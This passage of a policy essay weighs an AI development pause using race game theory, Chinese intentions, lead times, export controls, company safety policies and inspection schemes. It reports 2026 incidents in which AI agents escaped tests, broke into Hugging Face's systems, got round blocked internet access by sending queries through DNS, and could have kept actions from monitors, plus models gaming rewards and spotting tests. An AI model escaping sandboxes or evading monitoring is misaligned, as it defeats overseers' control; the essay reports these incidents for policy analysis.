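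Most of these replies object to regulation, which sets a country back much less than a pause does. Suppose a law makes every company test its models for a month before release. Every model then comes out a month late, but the delay does not grow from one model to the next. If the law instead made development 10 percent slower, the country would lose about five weeks in the first year and another five in the second. A delay that accumulates like this could matter if it were large enough, but people who say that China would not do the same seldom estimate its size.

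### The case for slowing down

Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, had answered much of this three months before the letter. At the time, many people who feared AI might kill everyone still thought trying to slow it down was hopeless. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that they had dismissed the idea too quickly. She did not claim to know whether any particular way of slowing down was wise, though her first guess was "probably". She wanted people to examine the options before giving up on them.

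She gave examples of valuable technologies that people had held back for safety or ethical reasons. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about half a million people a year worldwide. Few countries have pursued cloning or genetically altering people, even though they have no explicit agreement against it. She concluded that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than most people assume. Her examples show that restraint is possible, but they are less persuasive about AI, because no government expected a strep A vaccine to determine who would dominate the world.

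Grace also objected to how people use the word "we". An American who says "if we slow down, China will win" is planning on behalf of the United States, but other people can act too. If the United States would slow down but for China, then China is in an excellent position to reduce the danger, because it could propose that both slow down and expect the Americans to agree. Grace had recently written to about a thousand researchers in Asia. About a hundred replied, and she found them much like researchers in America.

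She mainly argued that winning a race is worth little if the winner can't control what it has built. She illustrated this with simple games in which two players each own ten units of wealth. In an ordinary arms race, building a weapon costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other owns. Each player is then better off building, whether or not the other builds. But if building is certain to destroy everything, neither player has a reason to build, even if the other does.

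In her third game, if one or both players build the weapon, there is a 50 percent chance that both lose everything. If the weapon does not destroy everything, the arms race goes on as before. Each player's expected results are as follows.

| A player's choice | The other does not build | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Does not build | 0 | −10 |
| Builds | −1 | −6 |

Each player now does best to copy the other. Grace worked out only the 50 percent case, but the same arithmetic applies to other chances of destruction. Below 45 percent, a player should always build. Between 45 and 90 percent it should copy its rival, and above 90 percent it should never build. So Grace has shown that racing can be a mistake, but in this game a player should stop while its rival continues only if destruction is very likely.

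Grace imagined a friend who objected that even a slim hope is worth racing for, because the winner might decide the whole future and the rival has worse values. She replied that any people with a vast intelligence at their disposal would probably have a similar chance of creating something good. The friend answered that the rival might be more foolish and make its early mistakes permanent. Grace then built a more complicated model.

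In one example from that model, an AI built without adequate safety work has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom and another 7 percent chance of locking the world into a mediocre outcome. The rival puts all its effort into winning. A player that puts all its effort into safety gives up a 50 percent chance of finishing first, but half of its safety work also helps the rival. Grace found that the player should still choose safety, because a rival's victory with some safety was better than its own victory with none. This argument for restraint is more promising than the one from the simple game, since it works when the danger is small and the rival is racing. But it depends on the rival using the safety work, and Grace warned that her models were probably not very good and that their results changed with the assumptions.

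Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, took a similar view of the value of winning. They argue that a race could go wrong because the rival wins, because the fear of losing starts a war, or because the winner loses control of its AI. Racing makes loss of control more likely, since it leaves less time for research on making AI do what people intend and encourages both sides to keep secrets. But they also mention the "unilateralist's curse", under which the least cautious developer determines what happens to everyone, so a country that stops alone removes only its own contribution to the danger.

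### How danger changes the game

The prisoner's dilemma, with its payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, leaves out the possibility of an accident that ruins both sides. Suppose that each side that continues has an independent probability *p* of causing a disaster worth 0 to both, and that the payoffs are amounts that countries try to maximise on average.

If the rival stops, a country gets 3 by stopping too. If the country continues instead, it gets 4 when it avoids disaster, so its average payoff is 4(1 − *p*). Stopping is better when 3 > 4(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is more than 1/4.

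If the rival continues, a country that stops gets 1 provided the rival avoids disaster, for an average of 1 − *p*. A country that also continues gets 2 only if both avoid disaster, for an average of 2(1 − *p*)². Stopping is better when 1 > 2(1 − *p*), or when *p* is more than 1/2. The table gives the averages for three levels of danger.

| Outcome for a country | *p* = 10% | *p* = 40% | *p* = 60% |
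|---|---|---|---|
| It continues alone | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Both stop | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both continue | 1.62 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| It stops alone | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

At 10 percent the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and at 40 percent it is a stag hunt. At 60 percent a country should stop even if its rival will not.

Between the two thresholds, a country that cannot see what its rival is doing has to decide based on how likely it thinks the rival is to stop. The likelihood it needs falls quickly as the danger grows. When *p* is 30 percent, it should stop only if it thinks the rival is at least 58 percent likely to stop, but when *p* is 40 percent, a one in six chance is enough.

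The second threshold depends heavily on the assumption that the risks are independent. American and Chinese developers use similar methods, which may be either safe for both or fatal for both. In the extreme case, as in Grace's third game, disaster is as likely if one side continues as if both do. If both continue, each then gets 2(1 − *p*) on average, twice what a country gets by stopping alone, so stopping while the rival continues would not be worthwhile at any level of danger short of certainty. The threshold for stopping when the rival stops would still be 1/4.

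The value given to disaster matters just as much. A payoff of 0 makes human extinction only one step worse than losing the race, and most people would think it far worse. If disaster is worth −10 and the risks are independent, stopping is the better response to a rival that stops once *p* exceeds 1/14, or about 7 percent, and to a rival that continues once *p* exceeds 1/12, or about 8 percent. But for somebody who thinks defeat is as bad as extinction, stopping alone is worth 0, so continuing is always the better response to a rival that continues.

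Schmidt himself later described the second way of thinking in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang. They recalled the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warned, in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a "double-digit risk" of losing control of AI if the alternative was lagging behind a rival. They compared several powers doing this to global Russian roulette. Schmidt's 2023 argument leads to such risk-taking if nobody asks how large the danger is.

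### How large the disputants think the danger is

Few people on either side have put a number on the risk. Grace wrote in 2022 that the median researcher in her survey put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5 to 10 percent. She also wrote that about half of the researchers were more pessimistic than she was, so her own estimate must have been near that range. Musk, who signed the letter, has since spoken of a 20 percent chance of extinction, according to an opinion column in The Journal. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic and has argued for keeping ahead of China, said in September 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Schmidt gave no figure when he rejected the pause.

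If disaster is worth 0, the thresholds are 1/4 and 1/2, and none of these estimates is above either. Even Musk should then prefer continuing alone to a mutual halt, but only slightly, since the first would be worth 3.2 to him and the second 3. If disaster is worth −10, both thresholds fall well below his estimate. People who agree on how likely disaster is can therefore disagree about stopping if they disagree about how much worse extinction is than defeat.

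The estimates also differ from *p* because they cover the total danger from everyone who builds advanced AI, whereas *p* is the danger from one side. If two sides continue and their risks are independent, a total danger of 20 percent means that each contributes about 11 percent. The estimates don't refer to any particular six months either, and very few people thought that the next model after GPT-4 had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. The signatories needed to show that a six-month pause would make later, more dangerous systems safer, which depends on whether the proposed safety rules would have worked.

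No survey can settle what *p* is. Rendall and colleagues point out that developers have seen AI systems knowingly break rules to get a reward, and that the latest systems can often detect when someone is testing them. This makes reassuring test results harder to trust, which is a good reason to raise a very low estimate of *p* but not enough to determine whether it should be 5 percent or 50.

### Whether China is racing

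Some researchers dispute Schmidt's first premise, about what China would do, because they think Americans have largely invented the rival they are racing. In the best-known statement of this view, *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence to dominate the world is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) makes the same case at more length, adding that many of the story's promoters profit from it and that the real race is among American companies.

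He and Heeks (2025), in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, also found that state actors and policy commentators drive much of this talk because they see AI as vital to national security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubted that there was yet a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI about as capable as people at most mental work.

The Chinese government's published plans give this view some support. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the most detailed national plan, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and aims to spread AI through ordinary industries. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The state has made no concerted effort to centralize the country's computing power, which it probably would do if it were trying to build superintelligence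 itself. Chinese companies also spend much less than American ones. Zhipu AI, one of the most ambitious, had raised about two billion dollars, while Microsoft alone had invested thirteen billion in OpenAI.

Other evidence suggests that China would not stop. In 2017 the Chinese government announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes an order that Xi Jinping gave in October 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also cites a Bank of China announcement of a trillion-yuan investment and a Reuters report that the authorities had told leading AI specialists to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons.

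The works that support Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim are not fully independent. The article in Transformer is by one of his co-authors and draws on their joint research, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are two of the three people who wrote the 2026 paper that quotes him. A government can also keep its most important programme out of its public plans, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. But a secret AI programme on this scale would be harder to hide than anthrax because it would need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity.

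On balance the evidence suggests that the Chinese government wants to lead in AI but was not, at least until early 2026, organising a national effort to reach superintelligence first. This doesn't refute Schmidt, whose argument required only that Chinese laboratories would keep working. A Chinese company that wants better factory software has no reason to stop because an American competitor has.

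Whether China wants superintelligence or mainly useful products affects what the United States should fear and what China might accept. A government that mainly wants useful products would give up little by agreeing not to build superintelligence, so the two countries might be in a stag hunt. If American officials insist there is a race, they may create one through the security dilemma. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the research institute New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. She recalled a Chinese participant saying that the plan's opening words about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules.

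### How long a leader can pause

If a leader pauses while a rival *L* months behind continues at its usual pace, the rival catches up in *L* months. But following is easier than leading, because a follower can copy what the leader has already done, so the rival may slow down when it has nobody to copy. If it slows to a fraction *r* of its former pace, it catches up in *L*/*r* months. For example, a rival 4 months behind would take 8 months at half its former pace.

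| Rival's distance behind | Full pace | Half pace | Quarter pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 14 months | 14 months | 28 months | 56 months |

If the leader keeps pausing after that, it gradually falls behind. After a pause of *T* months, the rival is ahead by *rT* − *L* months of work at its old pace. With a lead of 4 months and a rival at half pace, a one-year pause would leave the former leader only 2 months behind.

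Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. On those figures, American laboratories with an average lead could have paused for as long as the 2023 letter asked and stayed just ahead, even if Chinese laboratories had kept working at full pace. With the shortest lead, they would have stayed ahead only if the Chinese laboratories had slowed down.

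Newer measurements cover only parts of the question. In May 2026 Epoch AI compared open models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. Many leading Chinese developers release their models openly and most leading American ones do not, so this also serves as a comparison of China and the United States. It is a rough one, because some American models are open and some Chinese models are closed. The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 comparison covers only cyber tasks, such as finding weaknesses in computer systems, and a country could be close behind in those but further behind in scientific research.

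Neither measurement covers models that companies have built but not released, or how many copies of a model each country has the chips to run. Above all, neither measures *r*, because the American companies have never all stopped and nobody has seen how fast Chinese developers would move without them.

Followers probably depend on the leader. Lawfare describes AI knowledge as "leaky" and notes that others rapidly copy and distil it. Distilling a model means training a new one on its answers, which is much cheaper than starting from scratch. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign affairs institute oiip, finds that open models have repeatedly come close to the best closed ones within months. A commentator at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely even if American ones reach superintelligence, and points out that the United States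 could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

But the formula probably overstates how long a leader that stops would stay ahead, because the rival can still copy its best models and published methods. The rival could cover much of the distance at its usual pace and slow down only as it neared the point where the leader had stopped. A leader 4 months ahead might then have little more than 4 months before the rival caught up. The rival's reliance on imitation would slow it mainly after that, when it had to make its own discoveries. A leader that has kept its discoveries secret can expect to stay ahead longer.

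A pause also need not stop all of the leader's work. Under the terms of the 2023 letter, American companies could have kept improving their existing systems and accumulating chips, then trained a much larger model as soon as the pause ended and quickly regained some of their lead. The leader would therefore lose less by pausing, but the period after the pause could be more dangerous, because the new model might be a bigger advance than anyone had prepared for.

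Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States should race to build a healthy lead, so that it could "cash in" part of it when AI was rapidly improving itself and devote the time to safety. This is a reasonable argument against using up the lead by pausing too early, but it supports racing only if the leader will really stop when that moment arrives. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would, because the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be under control. A government that had told its voters for years that any delay would hand the future to China would also struggle to explain why it was now delaying.

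### Chips and export controls

The leader can affect how quickly its rival catches up, because training the best models takes large numbers of advanced chips, and American companies design most of them. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. If a shortage of chips slows Chinese developers, *r* falls and the United States could pause for longer before China caught up.

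A pause without such controls might speed the rival up. If American laboratories stopped training large models, they would need fewer new chips, and the manufacturers would look for other customers. But the controls work slowly and imperfectly. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Transformer that with fewer chips and less capital it wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scale. Some laboratories there have concentrated on efficiency instead. David Sacks argued that refusing to sell chips to China would encourage it to make its own. He may be right in the long run, but a new chip industry takes many years to build, and the pause the letter proposed would end long before then.

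The Trump administration has since allowed Nvidia, the leading chip designer, to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. Supporters of the sales say that the United States wins when the world runs on American technology. This is a coherent commercial aim, but the administration rejects a pause on the grounds that China would catch up, and the chips help China do so.

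## AI companies that promised to stop and companies that did, 2023–2026

No leading laboratory announced a pause in response to the 2023 letter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each promised in writing at some point to stop under certain conditions. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their work while competitors continued. The halts lasted only weeks, but they are better evidence than the race models in one respect, because the companies had real rivals and customers who could leave.

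### Four written promises

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) still presented the clause as a protection against racing.

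Under this promise, the company that is behind withdraws from the race so that the leader can be careful. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* shows why this could be sensible. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, a trailing team that stays in the race gets a payoff of 0.3. If it withdraws and the leader believes it, the leader can be completely safe, and the trailing team gets 0.6. With only two teams, the trailing one never does worse by withdrawing, because the leader's success is worth 1 − *e* to it, where *e* is enmity, and withdrawing makes that success certain.

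OpenAI's promise to step aside and help another project is less attractive when there are several rivals, because the others would keep racing. OpenAI had few serious competitors in 2018 and many by 2026. The promise also let OpenAI judge which projects shared its values, and it never stepped aside for anyone. OpenAI's April 2026 principles no longer include the promise, according to Euronews (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" to it, and that the remedy was to share the technology so widely that no one has the ring. Under that approach, no single project is supposed to win, so OpenAI would have no winner to step aside for.

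*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic adopted in September 2023. The policy defined levels of AI capability and the protections that each level required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before reaching the next level, regardless of its competitors' progress. It did not have to pause in May 2025, because it introduced stricter protections, mainly against help with biological weapons, in time to release a new model.

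Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which dates from 2023, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. But the April 2025 version lets OpenAI adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's.

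Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 had a looser rule. If a model reached a warning threshold before the protections were ready, the company would pause development or deployment, or take further steps such as more precise testing. A February 2025 revision added that the company's adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The promise to stop was therefore conditional, and it was weak from the start because the company could take other steps instead.

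The usual defence of such clauses is that one company's caution achieves little once a rival has been reckless. This is persuasive for misuse, because if anyone can already get instructions for making a pathogen from one company's model, a second model with the same flaw adds little danger. It is much less persuasive for loss of control, because each company's system might escape separately, and the second may add nearly as much danger as the first. OpenAI's condition about overall risk could in principle account for this, but OpenAI would assess that risk itself.

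### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's general pledge to pause development. It separates recommendations for the whole industry from what Anthropic will do by itself, which consists largely of a safety roadmap and risk reports, with provision for outside review. Anthropic would still delay development if it had a significant lead over competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe significant. Without such a lead, it would no longer stop just because its safeguards were inadequate.

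Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the world might become less safe. It said the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models.

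Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected the change to upset people who valued the sense that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had explicitly mentioned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

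He is right about the text, but he concedes that it was easy to misread, and a promise that people mistake for a binding one can do harm when the company drops it. GovAI notes that policies of this kind became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Employees may have joined Anthropic because they thought it would stop. A company that keeps the option to drop its promise is not really bound by it, and the people relying on that promise would want to know about the option.

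Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, saw a draft of the new policy and told Time that the change was a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with what the models could do. He also worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that would set off an alarm. Under the old policy, an employee could at least point to a level and ask whether its protections existed, while the terms "significant lead" and "significant risk" are much more open to argument.

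*Planning for AGI and beyond* gives some support to Anthropic's point about safety research. In it, OpenAI wrote that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. But a company that stops training larger models keeps the ones it has, and it could study them for months before they became too old to be useful. Anthropic's point is therefore a strong argument against a permanent halt but a weak one against a short halt.

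The new clause also does not apply when a pause would probably be most useful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams take the least care when they are closest together. If three companies are equally advanced, none has a significant lead, and all three could fully follow a rule like Anthropic's without ever stopping. A company that is ahead may not know it, since it can test its own unreleased models but not its rivals'.

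Yet it is hard to fault Anthropic for noticing that its pause would not bind anyone else. If it had pledged to stop in all circumstances, it might have given up its influence for very little. In the revision, Anthropic openly admitted what Jeans's argument would predict, that a competitor will not commit to falling behind. It had revised the policy four more times by July, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still had an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

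### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI, whose framework also allowed it to avoid stopping, stopped more work in 2026 than any other company has disclosed. It started with a small pause, described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). The company had paused employees' access to a model built for long tasks after seeing kinds of failure that its tests had missed.

The larger halts came after OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in Astra, a different model nearly ready for release. The halts mainly affected reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results.

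| What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research | Hugging Face break-in | Varied from task to task |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Break-in and Astra's cyber abilities | Until 28 August |
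| Parts of Astra's development and release | Astra's cyber abilities | Release on 3 September, with some small experiments still on hold |
| All training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | An agent got round internet restrictions on 20 September | Until 1 October |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Replacement released on 17 November |

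OpenAI's slowed release of Astra is the clearest case of a company keeping a written promise. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's framework required the slowdown and that OpenAI told the White House voluntarily. OpenAI did not invoke its clause about reckless rivals.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes what the company did with the time. OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools for its stronger models. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were to pause the activity.

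According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products while its largest run was on hold. Neither the August post nor OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the largest run's planned start date, so it is unclear how much time the company lost on it.

The results of the August work were mixed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a test that let models attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test itself, after the break-in, and a model that behaves well in a test resembling the last accident can still misbehave in a new way.

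### Anthropic's position in August

Four days before OpenAI's announcement of 18 August, Anthropic argued that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presents this as a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public. Both companies were preparing to go public, which gave them a particular reason not to look slow.

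A prisoner's dilemma would explain why a rival publicly refused to stop, but not why OpenAI stopped anyway. OpenAI's payoffs were probably different. It had just lost control of its agents, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits or stricter regulation. Several senior safety staff had already left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Jeans assumed that stopping weakens a competitor, but carrying on may weaken a company that depends on a few hundred sought-after researchers.

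In a post of 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Its models had also got into outside systems during tests; they had not escaped, but someone had given them internet access by mistake. These halts were narrower than OpenAI's and do not contradict Anthropic's argument from mid-August, which was about pausing the models themselves. They also show that a company can stop work without a pledge that obliges it to.

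Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought OpenAI's pause was a good sign. She argued that companies should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards, instead of fixing a delay in advance. This makes sense as engineering, but it lets the company decide when it has had enough time, and Freedman thought that market pressure would affect that decision.

### The September pause

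OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. Twenty-three days later, an agent in another training run had to identify the writer of a blog post from a set of clues. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the agent was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. It tried to contact a public chatbot, but the system blocked it. It then found that it could send questions out through DNS, the service that translates website names into numerical addresses. After the chatbot correctly told it the capital of France, the agent sent 18 more questions the same way.

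The failure mattered even though the harm was trivial. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The run also failed to stop automatically as it should have, which left staff confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, although the August rule allowed only 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm.

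OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. It permanently abandoned the model involved. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The 11 days are counted from the day of the incident. OpenAI decided on the wider pause only afterwards, so that pause must have been a little shorter.

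During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research systems. They found unknown flaws in the software, escaped from their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before resuming, and has since concluded that it should train its frontier models without live internet access. The pause therefore had a real effect, and its findings suggest that the August halt was too short, since nobody had found these escape routes before the largest run restarted.

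Outsiders could not easily tell whether the second halt was long enough. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, reported on 22 October that their trial review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year had found flaws, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

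Competitors had even less information, because OpenAI described the two-week pause only after it had ended and did not disclose the 1 October restart until 23 October. Osgood advised governments to announce each conciliatory step in advance and invite a response, since a rival cannot match a step it has not heard about. The August post contains no request to competitors. Even if OpenAI had good commercial reasons for this, we can't treat the lack of a matching halt as evidence that rivals would have refused one.

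### What the halts cost

OpenAI wrote in August that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The only part it quantified was monitoring, which uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the break-in probably cost between 4 and 15 million dollars. That is a small sum for a company that, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips.

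The permanent safeguards may well slow companies more than the halts did. The two pauses with a definite length total 25 days. At OpenAI's rate, monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing a task needs. A company with a fixed number of chips that monitored everything could therefore do only 1/1.2, or 83 percent, as much of the underlying work, losing the equivalent of two months over a year. OpenAI's real loss is presumably smaller, because it does not monitor everything and can buy more chips. But nobody calls this kind of ongoing overhead a pause, or claims that it lets China take the lead.

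The clearest commercial delay is that of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October, The Wall Street Journal reported in late September. OpenAI confirmed on 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The next version was released on 17 November, according to Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026), so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new Astra than OpenAI had planned. In the meantime, OpenAI had a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to sell them.

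Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 by then. If the halts had caused OpenAI to fall behind the leading companies, a comparison with that model should have shown it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at a twentieth of the cost. It also beat the older GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points while costing less than a third as much. OpenAI also cut the price of Astra by a fifth.

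These are a seller's claims about its own product, and Fable's score left out nine tasks. Even so, they make a serious relative loss unlikely. The absolute loss is harder to judge, because nobody knows what OpenAI would have released by November if it had never stopped. OpenAI also gave no figure for lost customers or revenue in its August and September posts. It could have kept its rank and still missed out on a good deal of business, particularly if its rivals were also slowing down.

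The halts did not keep OpenAI from building more dangerous models either. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language report on the launch, notes that both new models reached the critical level in cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a "high" rating for speeding up AI development. OpenAI stopped to make its models safer to build, never to prevent more dangerous ones, so the halts should be judged by whether they made building the models safer.

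By that standard, the companies have a respectable record of adopting halts, but the effects were less impressive. Two firms in a close race stopped valuable work, and OpenAI did so a second time within weeks of restarting, so competition does not make short halts impossible. These halts were an easy test of endurance, however, because no investor or minister had to watch a rival pull ahead for years. Even if Chinese competitors had gained all 25 days, that would have used up about a fifth of a four-month lead, the shortest that Epoch AI had found.

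The companies also had more to gain from stopping than a country usually would. Accidents had already happened on their own computers, and they could expect to get much of the benefit of fixing the causes. A government asked to halt AI because of a danger that may be years away would have to accept the disadvantages now and share the benefit with everyone, including its rivals.

The United States did not stop when OpenAI did, because customers and researchers could still go to Anthropic or Google. A national halt would remove these domestic alternatives but leave the foreign ones.

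## Proposals to stop only if rivals stop too, 2023–2026

A conditional halt would also cover the foreign alternatives, because it requires named rivals to stop too. This answers Jeans, who assumed that a country's rivals would continue after it halted. If the rivals refuse or cheat, the country continues its own work. Anthropic took this view in June 2026, arguing that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads the field (Quartz, 2026). It said a credible slowdown would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped.

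### What the parties have to settle

The parties to a conditional halt need a threshold that defines what they are stopping, a way to check compliance, a response to cheating and a rule for restarting. The 2023 open letter did not settle most of these. A halt with no rule for restarting is unstable because each party has to worry that another will decide first that the danger has passed.

Inspectors have to catch cheating soon enough that it brings no advantage, but not immediately. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, let *p* be the probability that the game continues for another month. A country that cheats in secret for *k* months gets 4 a month, then 2 a month once its rival finds out and resumes. Its expected total is (4 − 2*p*ᵏ)/(1 − *p*), compared with 3/(1 − *p*) if both keep their word. Cheating therefore brings no advantage as long as *p*ᵏ is at least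 one half, which gives inspectors six months to detect it if *p* is 0.9.

A proposal to stop only if rivals stop too assumes that the honest country can resume the competition on equal terms after a rival cheats. If a few months of secret work could set off an intelligence explosion of the kind I. J. Good described, resuming would come too late, and the threat to resume would not deter anyone.

The leader has some protection if cheating is discovered late, because a rival working in secret needs time to catch up. The follower lacks this protection, since a leader that cheats widens the gap immediately. China, as the follower, would therefore have at least as much reason as the United States to want strict inspections.

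### Checking that training has stopped

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that large training runs need chips, electricity and buildings, which inspectors can look for. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks superintelligence could kill everyone. The draft agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of Aguirre's estimate for GPT-4, and supervise those above 10²².

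The table shows how long a hidden set of chips would take to complete a run. The times are calculated for Nvidia H100 chips, a common type, each working at about 40 percent of its top speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling.

| Hidden chips | Electricity | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁵ operations |
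|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 5 years | 50 years |
| 100 | 140 kilowatts | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 1 month | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 3 days | 1 month |

Inspectors could start by counting chips. A handful of factories, most in Taiwan, make nearly all of the most advanced ones, so inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and check later that it is where it should be. They would miss chips that companies sold before the count began, smuggled chips, and any that China made in undeclared factories. Even if inspectors could account for 99 percent of the chips in a country that had a million, the country could use the other 10,000 to break the limit in three days. But it would need almost eight years to complete a training run a hundred times the size of GPT-4's with those chips, so it could violate the agreement long before it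 threatened to overtake anyone.

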